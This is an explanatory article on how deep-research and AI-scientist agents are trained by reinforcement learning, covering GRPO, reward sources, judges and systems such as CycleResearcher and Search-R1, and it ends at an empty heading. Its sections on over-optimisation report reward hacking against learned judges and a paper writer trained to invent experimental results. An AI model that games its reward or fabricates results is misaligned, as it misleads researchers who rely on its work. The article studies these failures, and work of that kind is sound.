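# Reinforcement learning of deep-research and AI-scientist agents, 2024–2026

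## What research agents are and how reinforcement learning trains them

Research agents are language models that carry out parts of scholarly or scientific work, such as searching for literature, summarising it, proposing ideas, planning studies or running experiments. Since 2024 developers have increasingly trained them by reinforcement learning. In this method a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare an answer with a stored solution or run code against tests. Most research tasks, such as surveying a field or planning a study, have no stored solution, so developers must first decide where the score will come from.

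Research agents fall into two broad families. A *deep research agent* searches in several steps, reads sources, and writes an answer or report that cites them. An *AI-scientist agent* does some of the research itself.

### One question, from first search to cited answer

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open deep research agent with eight billion parameters. The paper includes the agent's work on the question of how narrow and broad approaches to corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address. In CSR reports, companies account for their social and environmental conduct.

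The agent has four actions. *Think* produces reasoning text. *Search* (the paper's general term is "tool") sends a query to outside software and adds the results to the text so far. *Answer* writes the final response and ends the attempt. *Cite*, used inside the answer, wraps a claim in a tag that points to a source.

The attempt opens with a think step, in which the agent splits the question in two, what a company reports and whom it reports to, and lists the kinds of source that could settle each part. The agent then runs its first search, using roughly the question's own keywords. The search engine returns a handful of snippets, each with an identifier, a title, a web address and a sentence or two of text. According to one, from an article on mandatory CSR reporting, the choice between narrow and broad depends on views about the intended scope and target audience. Another, from a working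 paper, mentions the option of limiting reports to what securities law requires.

In a second think step, the model writes that it still lacks explicit language from reporting standards. It then searches for AA1000, a standard built on consultation with stakeholders. Further results compare GRI, a standard for a wide audience, with SASB, which is aimed at investors. The plan called for at least four searches, but after three the model treats the material as sufficient, while noting that a source defining the two terms directly would be ideal. It answers that narrow reporting covers a limited set of issues, often the legally required ones, for investors and regulators, while broad reporting covers whatever matters to a wider circle of employees, suppliers, communities and campaign groups. The model tags each claim with a snippet's identifier.

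Some of these citations go slightly beyond what their sources state. The answer cites an article for the claim that a broad approach targets a broader audience, but the article's snippet only links the choice of approach to views about the audience. The claim is probably true, and few readers would object. Training on open-ended questions requires detecting such mismatches and deciding whether to lower the reward for them, thousands of times and without human review.

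Other agents follow much the same loop with different tools. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes it as a cycle of thought, action and observation, in which each action depends on the whole history. A poor first query can therefore weaken every later step. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives its agent three tools, for searching, opening a page, and finding a keyword within the page.

### Agents that do some of the science

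*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides the work of AI-scientist agents into six stages, from literature retrieval through ideas and experiments to scientific writing and whole papers. The AI Scientist, the system described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), covers the process from idea to paper. It generates ideas, checks them against existing literature in the Semantic Scholar database, and discards those that are too similar. It then runs experiments, either from a code template or by writing code from scratch and searching over a tree of variants. After each experiment, it takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. Finally, it writes a paper in conference format, which an automated reviewer grades.

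A pipeline like this can run on prompts alone, with the weights of the underlying model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and it can target a single stage, such as planning. *Idea2Plan* (2025) describes planning as the bridge between an idea and its implementation, and most earlier systems did not treat it as a separate objective. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) train a model to write research plans. One of the research goals it plans for is a fully automated way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The model only writes the plan, and a human researcher still has to refine it and carry it out.

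### Policy, rollout and reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's policy as a function from the text so far to a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model samples every thought, query and citation from that distribution, one token at a time. A *rollout* is a complete attempt, from the question through all the searches to the final output. Because the model samples its tokens, several rollouts on the same question will usually differ, and training uses these differences.

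Training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. Each update raises the probability of the example's token at each position. For DR Tulu, the examples were search sessions produced by GPT-5, a much larger model from OpenAI. Shao and colleagues kept only the sessions that were in the right format and, when the question had a known short answer, reached that answer. SFT gets the model into the habit of searching, but it doesn't reward attempts that improve on the examples.

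Reinforcement learning trains the policy on questions without demonstrations. The policy produces rollouts, a *reward* function assigns each one a number, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the higher-scoring rollouts. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward credits individual steps. In both cases, the update should exclude text returned by the search engine, so Shao and colleagues mask tool outputs during training.

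Left to itself, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from sensible prose, toward whatever text happens to score well. The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler. It grows as the policy's probabilities depart from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model that came out of SFT. For a question q and an output o, the divergence is

D_KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of log [ policy(o | q) / reference(o | q) ],

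where the average runs over outputs that the policy itself writes. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.2, that token contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A coefficient then sets how much the total counts against the reward. Some trainers do without the brake: *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to make exploration easier, following the training recipe in *DAPO* (2025).

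### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Much of the training of research agents uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison. For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ, receives the *advantage*

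Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that the policy attempts a question four times and that the first and last attempts reach the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, which makes the four advantages +1, −1, −1, +1. (The exact values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give ±0.87.)

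With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage. Training then makes the tokens of the first and last attempts more probable and those of the middle two less probable. This assigns credit crudely. If a good answer came after one useful search and two useless ones, all three searches become more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move token probabilities far from their old values in a single update.

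Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, receive extra weight. A different case is more worrying for research tasks. Suppose a judge, a language model that grades outputs, gives four reports scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The standard deviation is now 0.005, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if two reports were right and two were wrong. If the 0.01 difference is noise, it affects the policy as strongly as a real difference between right and wrong would.

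If all four rewards are equal, whether from four successes or four failures, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero. A KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but the rewards contribute nothing to the update. To avoid this, *DAPO* samples extra questions and discards those on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to search agents. Graded tasks have the same problem when every plan gets the same score, such as eight out of ten on a list of criteria.

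### Where the number can come from

GRPO works with any number in the place of rᵢ. For research agents, trainers have drawn it from five main sources.

| Reward source | What it measures | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Whether a short final answer matches a stored one | Very low per rollout; someone must build the question set | Almost none |
| Simulated review | The score that a reviewer model gives to an idea or paper | One or a few model calls, plus past reviews if the reviewer needs training | Seconds to minutes |
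| Rubric with judge | How far an output meets a list of criteria, in a judge's reading | A model call or several per output, plus the writing of the criteria | Seconds to minutes |
| Citation-trained judge | Which work a model expects to draw more citations | Low per comparison, after training on citation records | Seconds in use, but the citations behind it took months or years to accumulate |
| Executed experiment | The measured result of code or a procedure that someone actually ran | Computing time, engineering, sometimes laboratory work | Minutes to days for code, much longer in a laboratory |

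*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier. The verifier should be sound, meaning that what it accepts tends to be true. Checking an output should take little work compared with producing it. The verifier should also be robust under optimisation, so that a model trained against it cannot systematically collect reward for false claims. The paper argues that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet all three conditions today.

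Even checkable answers and executed experiments, which look safest by that standard, have weaknesses. An agent can search badly and still guess the correct short answer. A completed experiment verifies only the number it produces, which may not support the claim someone wants to draw from it. Experiments are also too expensive in many fields. Goel and colleagues point out that medicine has no faithful simulator, and that letting a half-trained model learn by trial and error in the real world would waste resources and raise ethical concerns. So judges of some kind score most open-ended work.

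### Why a judge can teach a model as good as itself

Reward from a judge makes most sense when grading an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a hard sudoku may take an hour to complete and a minute to check. Researchers usually call this asymmetry the *generator–verifier gap*.

Swamy and colleagues use the gap to explain why it can help to follow the common recipe of training a reward model on human preferences and then training the policy on the reward model. In theory, the extra step can only lose information compared with training the policy directly on the preferences. They argue that a rule for recognising good output can be much simpler than a rule for producing it. The data are then enough to learn the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning has to search only among the policies that are best by that rule.

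The gap is not universal, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses cases in which it seems to disappear or even reverse. New research ideas are also a difficult case, because judging whether an idea is good may take as much expertise as coming up with it, or several months of experiments.

Trainers can widen the gap on purpose. *RLSR* (2025) describes giving the judge tools that the policy lacks. For example, the judge may run code to check a mathematical answer that the policy had to reach by reasoning alone. Trainers can also give the judge *privileged information*, which is material that the policy does not see. Goel and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model they are training as the judge, so it has no advantage in ability, but they give it a list of requirements taken from the published paper behind each research goal. For the goal about tool documentation, one requirement is that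 the method should decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the text. The judge only has to check for this idea, which the policy has to come up with itself. Shao and colleagues supply privileged information one step earlier, to the model that writes the grading criteria, which sees documents from web searches and several rollouts side by side.

Drawing the list from one paper is a weakness because the list then describes only one successful solution. A plan that solves the stopping problem in a different but equally good way may lose the mark.

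### Over-optimisation and the held-out judge

Even a well-informed judge makes mistakes, and an agent trained against it tends to learn to exploit them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that when the verifier is a learned model, maximising its score is mathematically equivalent to an adversarial attack on it. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in ways that do not serve the task's purpose, for instance by padding a report because the judge favours length. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training when the reward still rises but true quality no longer does.

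Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this without paying people to grade every output. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of outputs, a separate proxy model learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the proxy. They then plotted both models' scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to find where the two scores began to diverge.

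Part of the effect is plain statistics. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among outputs with proxy score x, the expected gold score is

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, an output that scores 2 on the proxy has a gold score of about 1 on average, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for lucky noise. In this simple model, the gold score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as when a feature of the output raises the proxy score but makes the work worse.

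In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the permitted KL divergence as a budget and ask how large it should be for a given amount of preference data used to train the proxy. This is a sensible way to think about the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can optimize against the judge but does not make the judge more accurate.

The training curve cannot show over-optimisation, because the reward rises whether or not the agent's work improves. Detecting it requires a *held-out judge*, a human or model whose verdicts were never used as reward. Goel and colleagues reserve human experts for the final evaluation. Shao and colleagues train against GPT-4.1-mini and evaluate on benchmarks that come with their own judges, including Google's Gemini models and, for health questions, GPT-4.1.

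That last judge counts as held out under the definition, but it is similar to the training judge and may well favor the same kinds of answers. Held-out judges vary in how independent they are. A different judge that grades from the same list of criteria will also miss whatever the list omits. A judge that developers repeatedly use to choose between versions of a model gradually becomes part of the training, even if its scores never enter the reward formula.

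## 2024: training on simulated peer review and small scientific tasks

Simulated peer review was first used to grade machine-written papers, and researchers began training on it only towards the end of 2024. In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version of a system of the same name that generates research ideas and turns them into papers. The system used prompts alone, with no further training of its four existing models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model started from small working code templates in three areas of machine learning. For each template, it proposed about fifty ideas and turned as many as it could into papers, at roughly $10 to $15 per paper.

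A reviewer based on GPT-4o graded the results. It read the text of each paper (it couldn't see figures), followed the reviewing guidelines of the NeurIPS conference, reconsidered its verdict over five rounds, and merged five such reviews into one. To check it, Lu and colleagues gave it 500 submissions to ICLR 2022, another machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 0.65. Humans scored 0.66 in a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. The reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that it should have rejected, against 17% for the humans, but wrongly rejected fewer good ones (39% against 52%). These error rates may be acceptable in a filter, but they are a problem in a reward, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reviewer wrongly accepts.

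Lu and colleagues also found that the model's review scores correlated with the average human score at 0.18, while the scores of two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14. They conclude that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than individual reviewers agree with each other. This comparison favors the model, because an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. If all reviewers are equally noisy and any two correlate at 0.14, one of them should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.21. By this estimate, the model did slightly worse than another human reviewer would have, and all of these correlations are very low.

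The generated papers averaged between 2.0 and about 4.1, depending on the model and topic, compared with around 6 for an accepted NeurIPS paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the system built by the company Sakana AI, reported that the system's reviewer rejected all seven papers the system wrote. The reviewer could also miss real faults despite its severity. One paper that Lu and colleagues examined closely described an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower was better on that measure. It also named the wrong graphics chips, and its "upscaling" layer did not effectively upscale anything. The automated review gave the paper a 5 and listed too few datasets and too little theory among its weaknesses. It came close to identifying the paper's actual errors only in a question about how the upscaling worked.

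### Training a paper writer against its reviewer

In November, simulated review went from grading papers to training the model that writes them. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reviewer, CycleReviewer, and then used its scores to train a paper writer, also called CycleResearcher.

CycleReviewer is a 123-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,189 papers from a collection of 4,991 ICLR 2024 submissions with more than 16,000 reviewer comments. Given a new paper, it writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most generous, each with a score from 1 to 10, and the average score is used as the reward.

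Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Weng and colleagues set one human reviewer aside and treated the average of the others' scores as the right answer. Individual humans were off by 1.16 points on average, GPT-4o by 2.24 and CycleReviewer by 0.92. Weng and colleagues report a 26.89% improvement over humans, but the drop from 1.16 to 0.92 is about 21%. Part of the advantage probably comes from averaging, since a lone reviewer's score reflects that person's quirks, while the model's score is the mean of a panel. On the decision to accept or reject, the model was right 74% of the time and individual humans 75%. Weng and colleagues caution that these measures capture the consistency of scores and leave out much of what expert review involves.

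SFT on about 12,700 accepted papers first taught the writer model to turn a list of references and their abstracts into an outline and a full text. For preference training, the model then wrote three papers for each of 4,152 reference lists from recent preprints. CycleReviewer scored the papers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the winner and loser of a *preference pair*. After each round of training, the model wrote new papers and the process repeated.

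The update rule is SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization. For each pair the loss, which training reduces, is

−log σ( β × W − β × L − γ ),

where W and L are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the winner and to the loser, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the lead that the winner should have. Suppose that β is 2, γ is 1, and both papers start at −1.0. The bracket comes to −1 and the loss to 1.31. If training moves the winner to −0.8 and the loser to −1.4, the bracket becomes 0.2 and the loss drops to 0.60.

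CycleReviewer's scores decide which paper wins but do not appear in this formula, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of three, and the middle paper is not used. Online reinforcement learning such as GRPO uses the reward of every rollout and keeps drawing new rollouts from the current policy. Preference optimisation instead trains on a batch of pairs from an earlier version of the model, so if the model picks up a bad habit halfway through the batch, nothing corrects it until the next round. Weng and colleagues describe their repeated rounds as "approximate online" training, which seems fair.

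SimPO also has no reference model, so it has no KL penalty. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two papers' likelihoods, the model can reduce it by making both papers less likely, as long as the losing paper's likelihood falls more. Weng and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards imitating the winning paper. Without this term, the model repeated itself, and its average simulated score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

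More important than any of this, Weng and colleagues had the writer invent its experimental results to save time. They disclose this, but it means the training rewarded convincing accounts of experiments that never took place.

| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer | Average score from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | – |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
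| CycleResearcher (12 billion parameters), one attempt | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher (12 billion parameters), best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

The writer scored slightly above human preprints and below accepted papers on CycleReviewer's scale. Preference training accounted for 0.24 points of its score. The largest version of the writer, with 123 billion parameters, scored 5.15, lower than the smallest version. CycleReviewer supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so none of these figures comes from a held-out judge. It also rated soundness on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the papers with invented results 2.71 and the human preprints 2.70.

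As an independent check, three human experts read ten CycleResearcher papers, selected by generating up to 100 candidates and keeping those that CycleReviewer scored highest. CycleReviewer scored papers selected this way 1.3 points above accepted papers, while the experts scored them 1.6 points below. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of accepted papers come from different samples and three experts can't stand in for a conference's reviewers. Still, the gap looks like over-optimisation through selection rather than training. The experts did prefer these papers to The AI Scientist's, so the simulated scores had some value. Weng and colleagues list reward hacking as a limitation and suggest updating the reviewer along with the writer.

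### Small tasks with known answers

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, avoided the judge by choosing smaller tasks. In December, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) released *Aviary*, a set of five environments, each with its own tasks, tools and reward. Two adapt existing benchmarks, one of school mathematics with a calculator and one of general-knowledge questions with access to Wikipedia. The other three are scientific.

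In the literature environment, the agent answers multiple-choice questions from LitQA2, each of which depends on a specific passage that the agent has to find in a local library of research papers. In the molecular cloning environment, the agent answers textbook-style questions from SeqQA, such as how many pieces an enzyme will cut a sequence into. It has software for annotating DNA, designing primers and simulating the assembly of fragments. The software numbers positions from zero, while the questions use numbering from one, so the agent must learn to convert. In the last environment, the agent proposes mutations to make a protein more stable, and a physics-based program estimates the effect.

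Narayanan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the literature and cloning questions. Their main method was *expert iteration*. The agent attempts the questions, the researchers keep the attempts whose reward passes a threshold and train the model on them with ordinary SFT, and the cycle repeats. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration doesn't use the failed attempts, and it cannot start without some successes. Before training, the model solved only 1% of the cloning questions, so the researchers first trained it on 2,841 successful attempts from a larger model.

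After that start, expert iteration added 14 percentage points on the cloning questions. On the literature questions, the model rose from 30% to as much as 72%, but most of the gain came from imitating 430 of the larger model's attempts and only a little from training on its own. That test set has 49 questions, so each is worth about two points. Taking a majority vote over 32 attempts added about 20 points on both sets. On cloning, the small model then beat an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every number of votes, at about a hundredth of the price per attempt. On the literature questions, Claude stayed ahead when its answers were also chosen by majority vote, scoring 89%.

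Both agents also beat human contractors with PhDs, though the humans did not have the same tools. Self-training left the cloning agent with shorter and less varied routes to an answer than those in the demonstrations. Narayanan and colleagues are modest about what the benchmarks mean, and write that the real test of such agents is whether they make new discoveries.

### Ideas scored on three dimensions

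In *LDC*, a paper from the same month that they have since revised, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) also used conference reviews to train a generator of research ideas. Their model reads an earlier paper and proposes a method and an experiment plan. They rewarded it separately for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness (how likely the idea is to achieve its aim) instead of giving one overall grade.

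The three reward models were trained on 3,271 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Human reviewers had rated novelty directly only for the 2023 papers. Llama 3 inferred all the other scores from each paper and its reviewers' comments. It based feasibility on factors such as dataset size and model complexity, and effectiveness mainly on the experimental results. The effectiveness model therefore learned to estimate how an idea's experiments would turn out, which is closer to a scientific question than whether a reviewer would like the paper. The idea generator was trained with SFT on 1,000 examples and then with PPO, an online reinforcement learning method.

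Fifteen experts rated ideas based on 30 papers. Llama-2-7B's overall score rose from 4.4 after SFT to 5.3 after reinforcement learning, about the same as the 5.2 for ResearchAgent, a prompted system. A newer Llama model, with extra controls for weighting the three dimensions sentence by sentence, scored 5.8. These ratings are better evidence than CycleResearcher's simulated scores because the gain from training also appeared when the judges had played no part in the training, but nobody ran the proposed experiments.

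The controls also exposed a conflict between novelty and feasibility. When Li and colleagues raised the novelty weight from 1 to 4, novelty rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9. An overall score, on which the method was already ahead, hides this trade-off, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out.

On 90 new ideas, the reward models' scores correlated with the experts' average scores at 0.74 for novelty, 0.77 for effectiveness and 0.83 for feasibility. The experts also agreed with one another least on novelty. The ideas came from three versions of the system that differed in quality, so some of the correlation may come from distinguishing better versions from worse ones. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model that can rank ideas from a single model.

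### Simulated review as a reward

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) chose a different reward because they considered peer review "a highly underspecified setting with minimal ground truth and considerable noise". Noise is the easiest of these problems to treat because averaging several reviews reduces it, though averaging doesn't correct for a fault that every reviewer overlooks. Because peer review is underspecified, a better experiment, smoother prose or a safer claim can raise a paper's score by the same amount, and training will favour whichever is easiest for the policy, though a better experiment was not an option for CycleResearcher.

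The lack of ground truth is the most serious of the three. An automated reviewer reads the paper that the policy wrote and has no data, code or laboratory records to check it against. It has no privileged information, in the sense used earlier, so a table of invented numbers can look the same as a table of measured ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited 133 accepted papers. Automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between edits that damaged the soundness of the work and cosmetic edits. The same survey mentions a study in which automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers by agents, many of them with fabricated or unsupported claims. Training a policy against such a reviewer therefore does little to reward sound work.

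Researchers had several reasons to use simulated peer review as a reward. A simulated review costs little (Lu and colleagues paid 25 to 50 cents each), and conferences such as ICLR publish thousands of human reviews to learn from. Weng and colleagues argue that their reviewer's consistency can complement human judgement. Li and colleagues add that reinforcement learning depends mostly on which of several ideas scores higher, so a reward model can be useful even if its absolute scores are wrong. Researchers have also kept improving the reviewers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several later ones trained with reinforcement learning, including one that consults retrieved literature. Li and colleagues also proposed predicted citations as another measure of an idea's quality, and other groups trained judges on citation records in 2026.

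Lu and colleagues' main argument was that a paper can describe almost any kind of study, and the conference system already has a standard way to evaluate papers. No other reward in 2024 applied to so many kinds of study. Training agents in Aviary, for instance, required questions with known answers.

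## Early 2025: rewards for short answers that can be checked

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent inside ChatGPT that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained it by end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using the same methods as for its earlier reasoning model o1. In end-to-end training, a single model learns the whole job instead of handling individual steps in a workflow that engineers wrote by hand. The agent scored 26.6% with browsing and Python tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions with short or multiple-choice answers, compared with 9.1% for o1.

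OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, adds that some training tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric. A reasoning model graded both kinds. The card doesn't give the number of tasks or the proportion of each kind. Academic groups began with tasks that had known answers, which they could reproduce using public datasets of questions with short stored answers.

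### Search-R1

In March, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models to search, rewarding them only for a correct final answer. The prompt instructs the model to reason first whenever it gets new information, to write a query between two search markers if it lacks a fact, and to put its answer between two answer markers without explanation. When the model finishes a query, software pauses it, runs the search, inserts the top three passages into the text, and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink. An attempt ends when the model answers or has taken four actions. The search engine covers a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, though other groups soon moved to the live web.

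In one test question, the model must name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace, and read that it was McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search for McComb's location before giving the correct answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as self-verification, but it may just be redundant, since the passage had already named the state and the extra search doesn't change the reward.

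The reward is 1 if the text between the answer markers matches the stored answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Good queries and correct formatting earn no credit. Jin and colleagues also avoided a learned reward model, partly because it would require extra compute and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward.

Search creates a problem that ordinary reasoning tasks don't have, because a rollout contains text that the policy did not write. Without a correction, a right answer would make the model more likely to produce the Wikipedia passages it had just read, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to produce them. Neither change has much to do with searching well. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text. If L(t) is the loss on token t, the training loss becomes

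sum of I(t) × L(t) / sum of I(t),

where I(t) is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine. The KL penalty gets the same mask. The model still reads the passages, but it no longer learns to imitate or avoid their wording. Masking raised the average score of the model with seven billion parameters (7B) from 0.343 to 0.431, and that of the 3B model from 0.262 to 0.303.

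The training questions came from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which together hold 169,615 questions according to *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026). Training ran for 500 steps on eight GPUs, mostly with PPO. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over seven test sets, five of which played no part in training. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches once and gives the passages it finds to a model without this training.

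| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| SFT | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |

These Search-R1 models started from base models, which had not learned to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned 3B model reached 0.325. Jin and colleagues report relative improvements over RAG of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. The comparison favors Search-R1 a little, because RAG had no training. Some of the gain could come from learning how these datasets phrase their answers, which strongly affects exact-match scores. On Natural Questions, where a single search is often enough, the 7B model still rose from 0.349 to 0.480.

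GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in long training runs. The collapse did the most harm to the 7B base model, which scored 0.350 with GRPO and 0.431 with PPO. In the other three comparisons at 3B and 7B, GRPO scored about 0.01 higher.

*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used reinforcement learning to train models to search without example reasoning steps to imitate. However, *ORBIT* (2026) lists SimpleDeepSearcher among the first projects to find that SFT on good search sessions worked better than reinforcement learning. The weak SFT result in the table does not show that reinforcement learning is generally better, because SFT results depend heavily on the training examples.

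### Harder questions and longer searches

Search-R1's training questions were easy by research standards. *ORBIT* notes that most of them can be answered with one or two searches. In the experiments of *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), Search-R1 led early in training, then stopped improving and got worse. That paper was promoting a rival method, but other developers also concluded that they needed harder questions and began generating them automatically.

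ASearcher trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on synthetic questions. Each question had a stored answer, so the reward could again come from checking the model's final answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that ASearcher's searches can run past 40 tool calls, ten times Search-R1's limit. Rollouts of that length finish at very different times, so ASearcher trains asynchronously and does not wait for the slowest one. The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the policy. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7B ASearcher answered 57.6% of questions from ten benchmarks correctly, compared with 50.9% for Search-R1.

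In June 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a commercial agent trained in a similar way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that wrote question–answer pairs and removed ambiguous, trivial or wrong ones. Some tasks were close to impossible without a particular tool, so the agent had to learn when to use it. The reward depends on the final answer, with a discount for long searches. In a correct attempt of T steps, step i receives

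r × γ^(T − i),

where r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, the first step of a ten-step success earns 0.63 and the first step of a twenty-step success earns 0.38. This would discourage a redundant search like the one about McComb. It could also discourage checking, because the formula can't tell a useless search from one that confirms a doubtful fact.

Moonshot AI reports that reinforcement learning accounted for almost all of its model's improvement from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent averaged 23 reasoning steps per task and accumulated more text than fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Moonshot therefore let it discard documents it no longer needed, which extended single attempts to more than 50 rounds.

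*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the fullest account of how to make such questions. The team's software walks at random through linked facts from the web to build a graph of people, places and things, then picks a small part of the graph and writes a question about it. To make the question harder, the software makes the clues vaguer, for example by merging entities with similar attributes so that no single clue identifies the answer. The answer is known in advance because the question is built from known facts.

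The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As in Search-R1, there is no bonus for correct formatting, which the model has already learned from SFT. The training method is a modified GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts at a question succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of the +1.73 it would get under standard GRPO, so hard questions no longer receive extra weight. The team found that learning from every failed attempt could eventually severely degrade the policy, so it excluded some failures, such as attempts that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. It also kept replacing questions that became too easy as the model improved.

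The resulting model, which has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, scored 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Much more than the reward contributed to this score. Before reinforcement learning, the model went through two rounds of further pre-training on synthetic agent behaviour and then SFT, and at the end the team averaged the weights of several variants. The Tongyi DeepResearch Team concludes that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm.

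OpenAI's 26.6% was a record in February 2025. Kimi-Researcher's 26.9% in June is best read as a tie, because sampling error alone is close to a point on an exam of this size. Tongyi DeepResearch passed both in September, but it scored 43.4% to OpenAI's 51.5% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Tongyi's results are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of who leads today. Agents' rollouts have also become longer. Search-R1 worked within 4,096 tokens, while rollouts in *REDSearcher* (2026) often reach 128,000. Stored answers remain in use. The search agent *LexiHorizon* (October 2026) still measures progress by whether a language model judges the final answer correct.

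### What partial credit did to training

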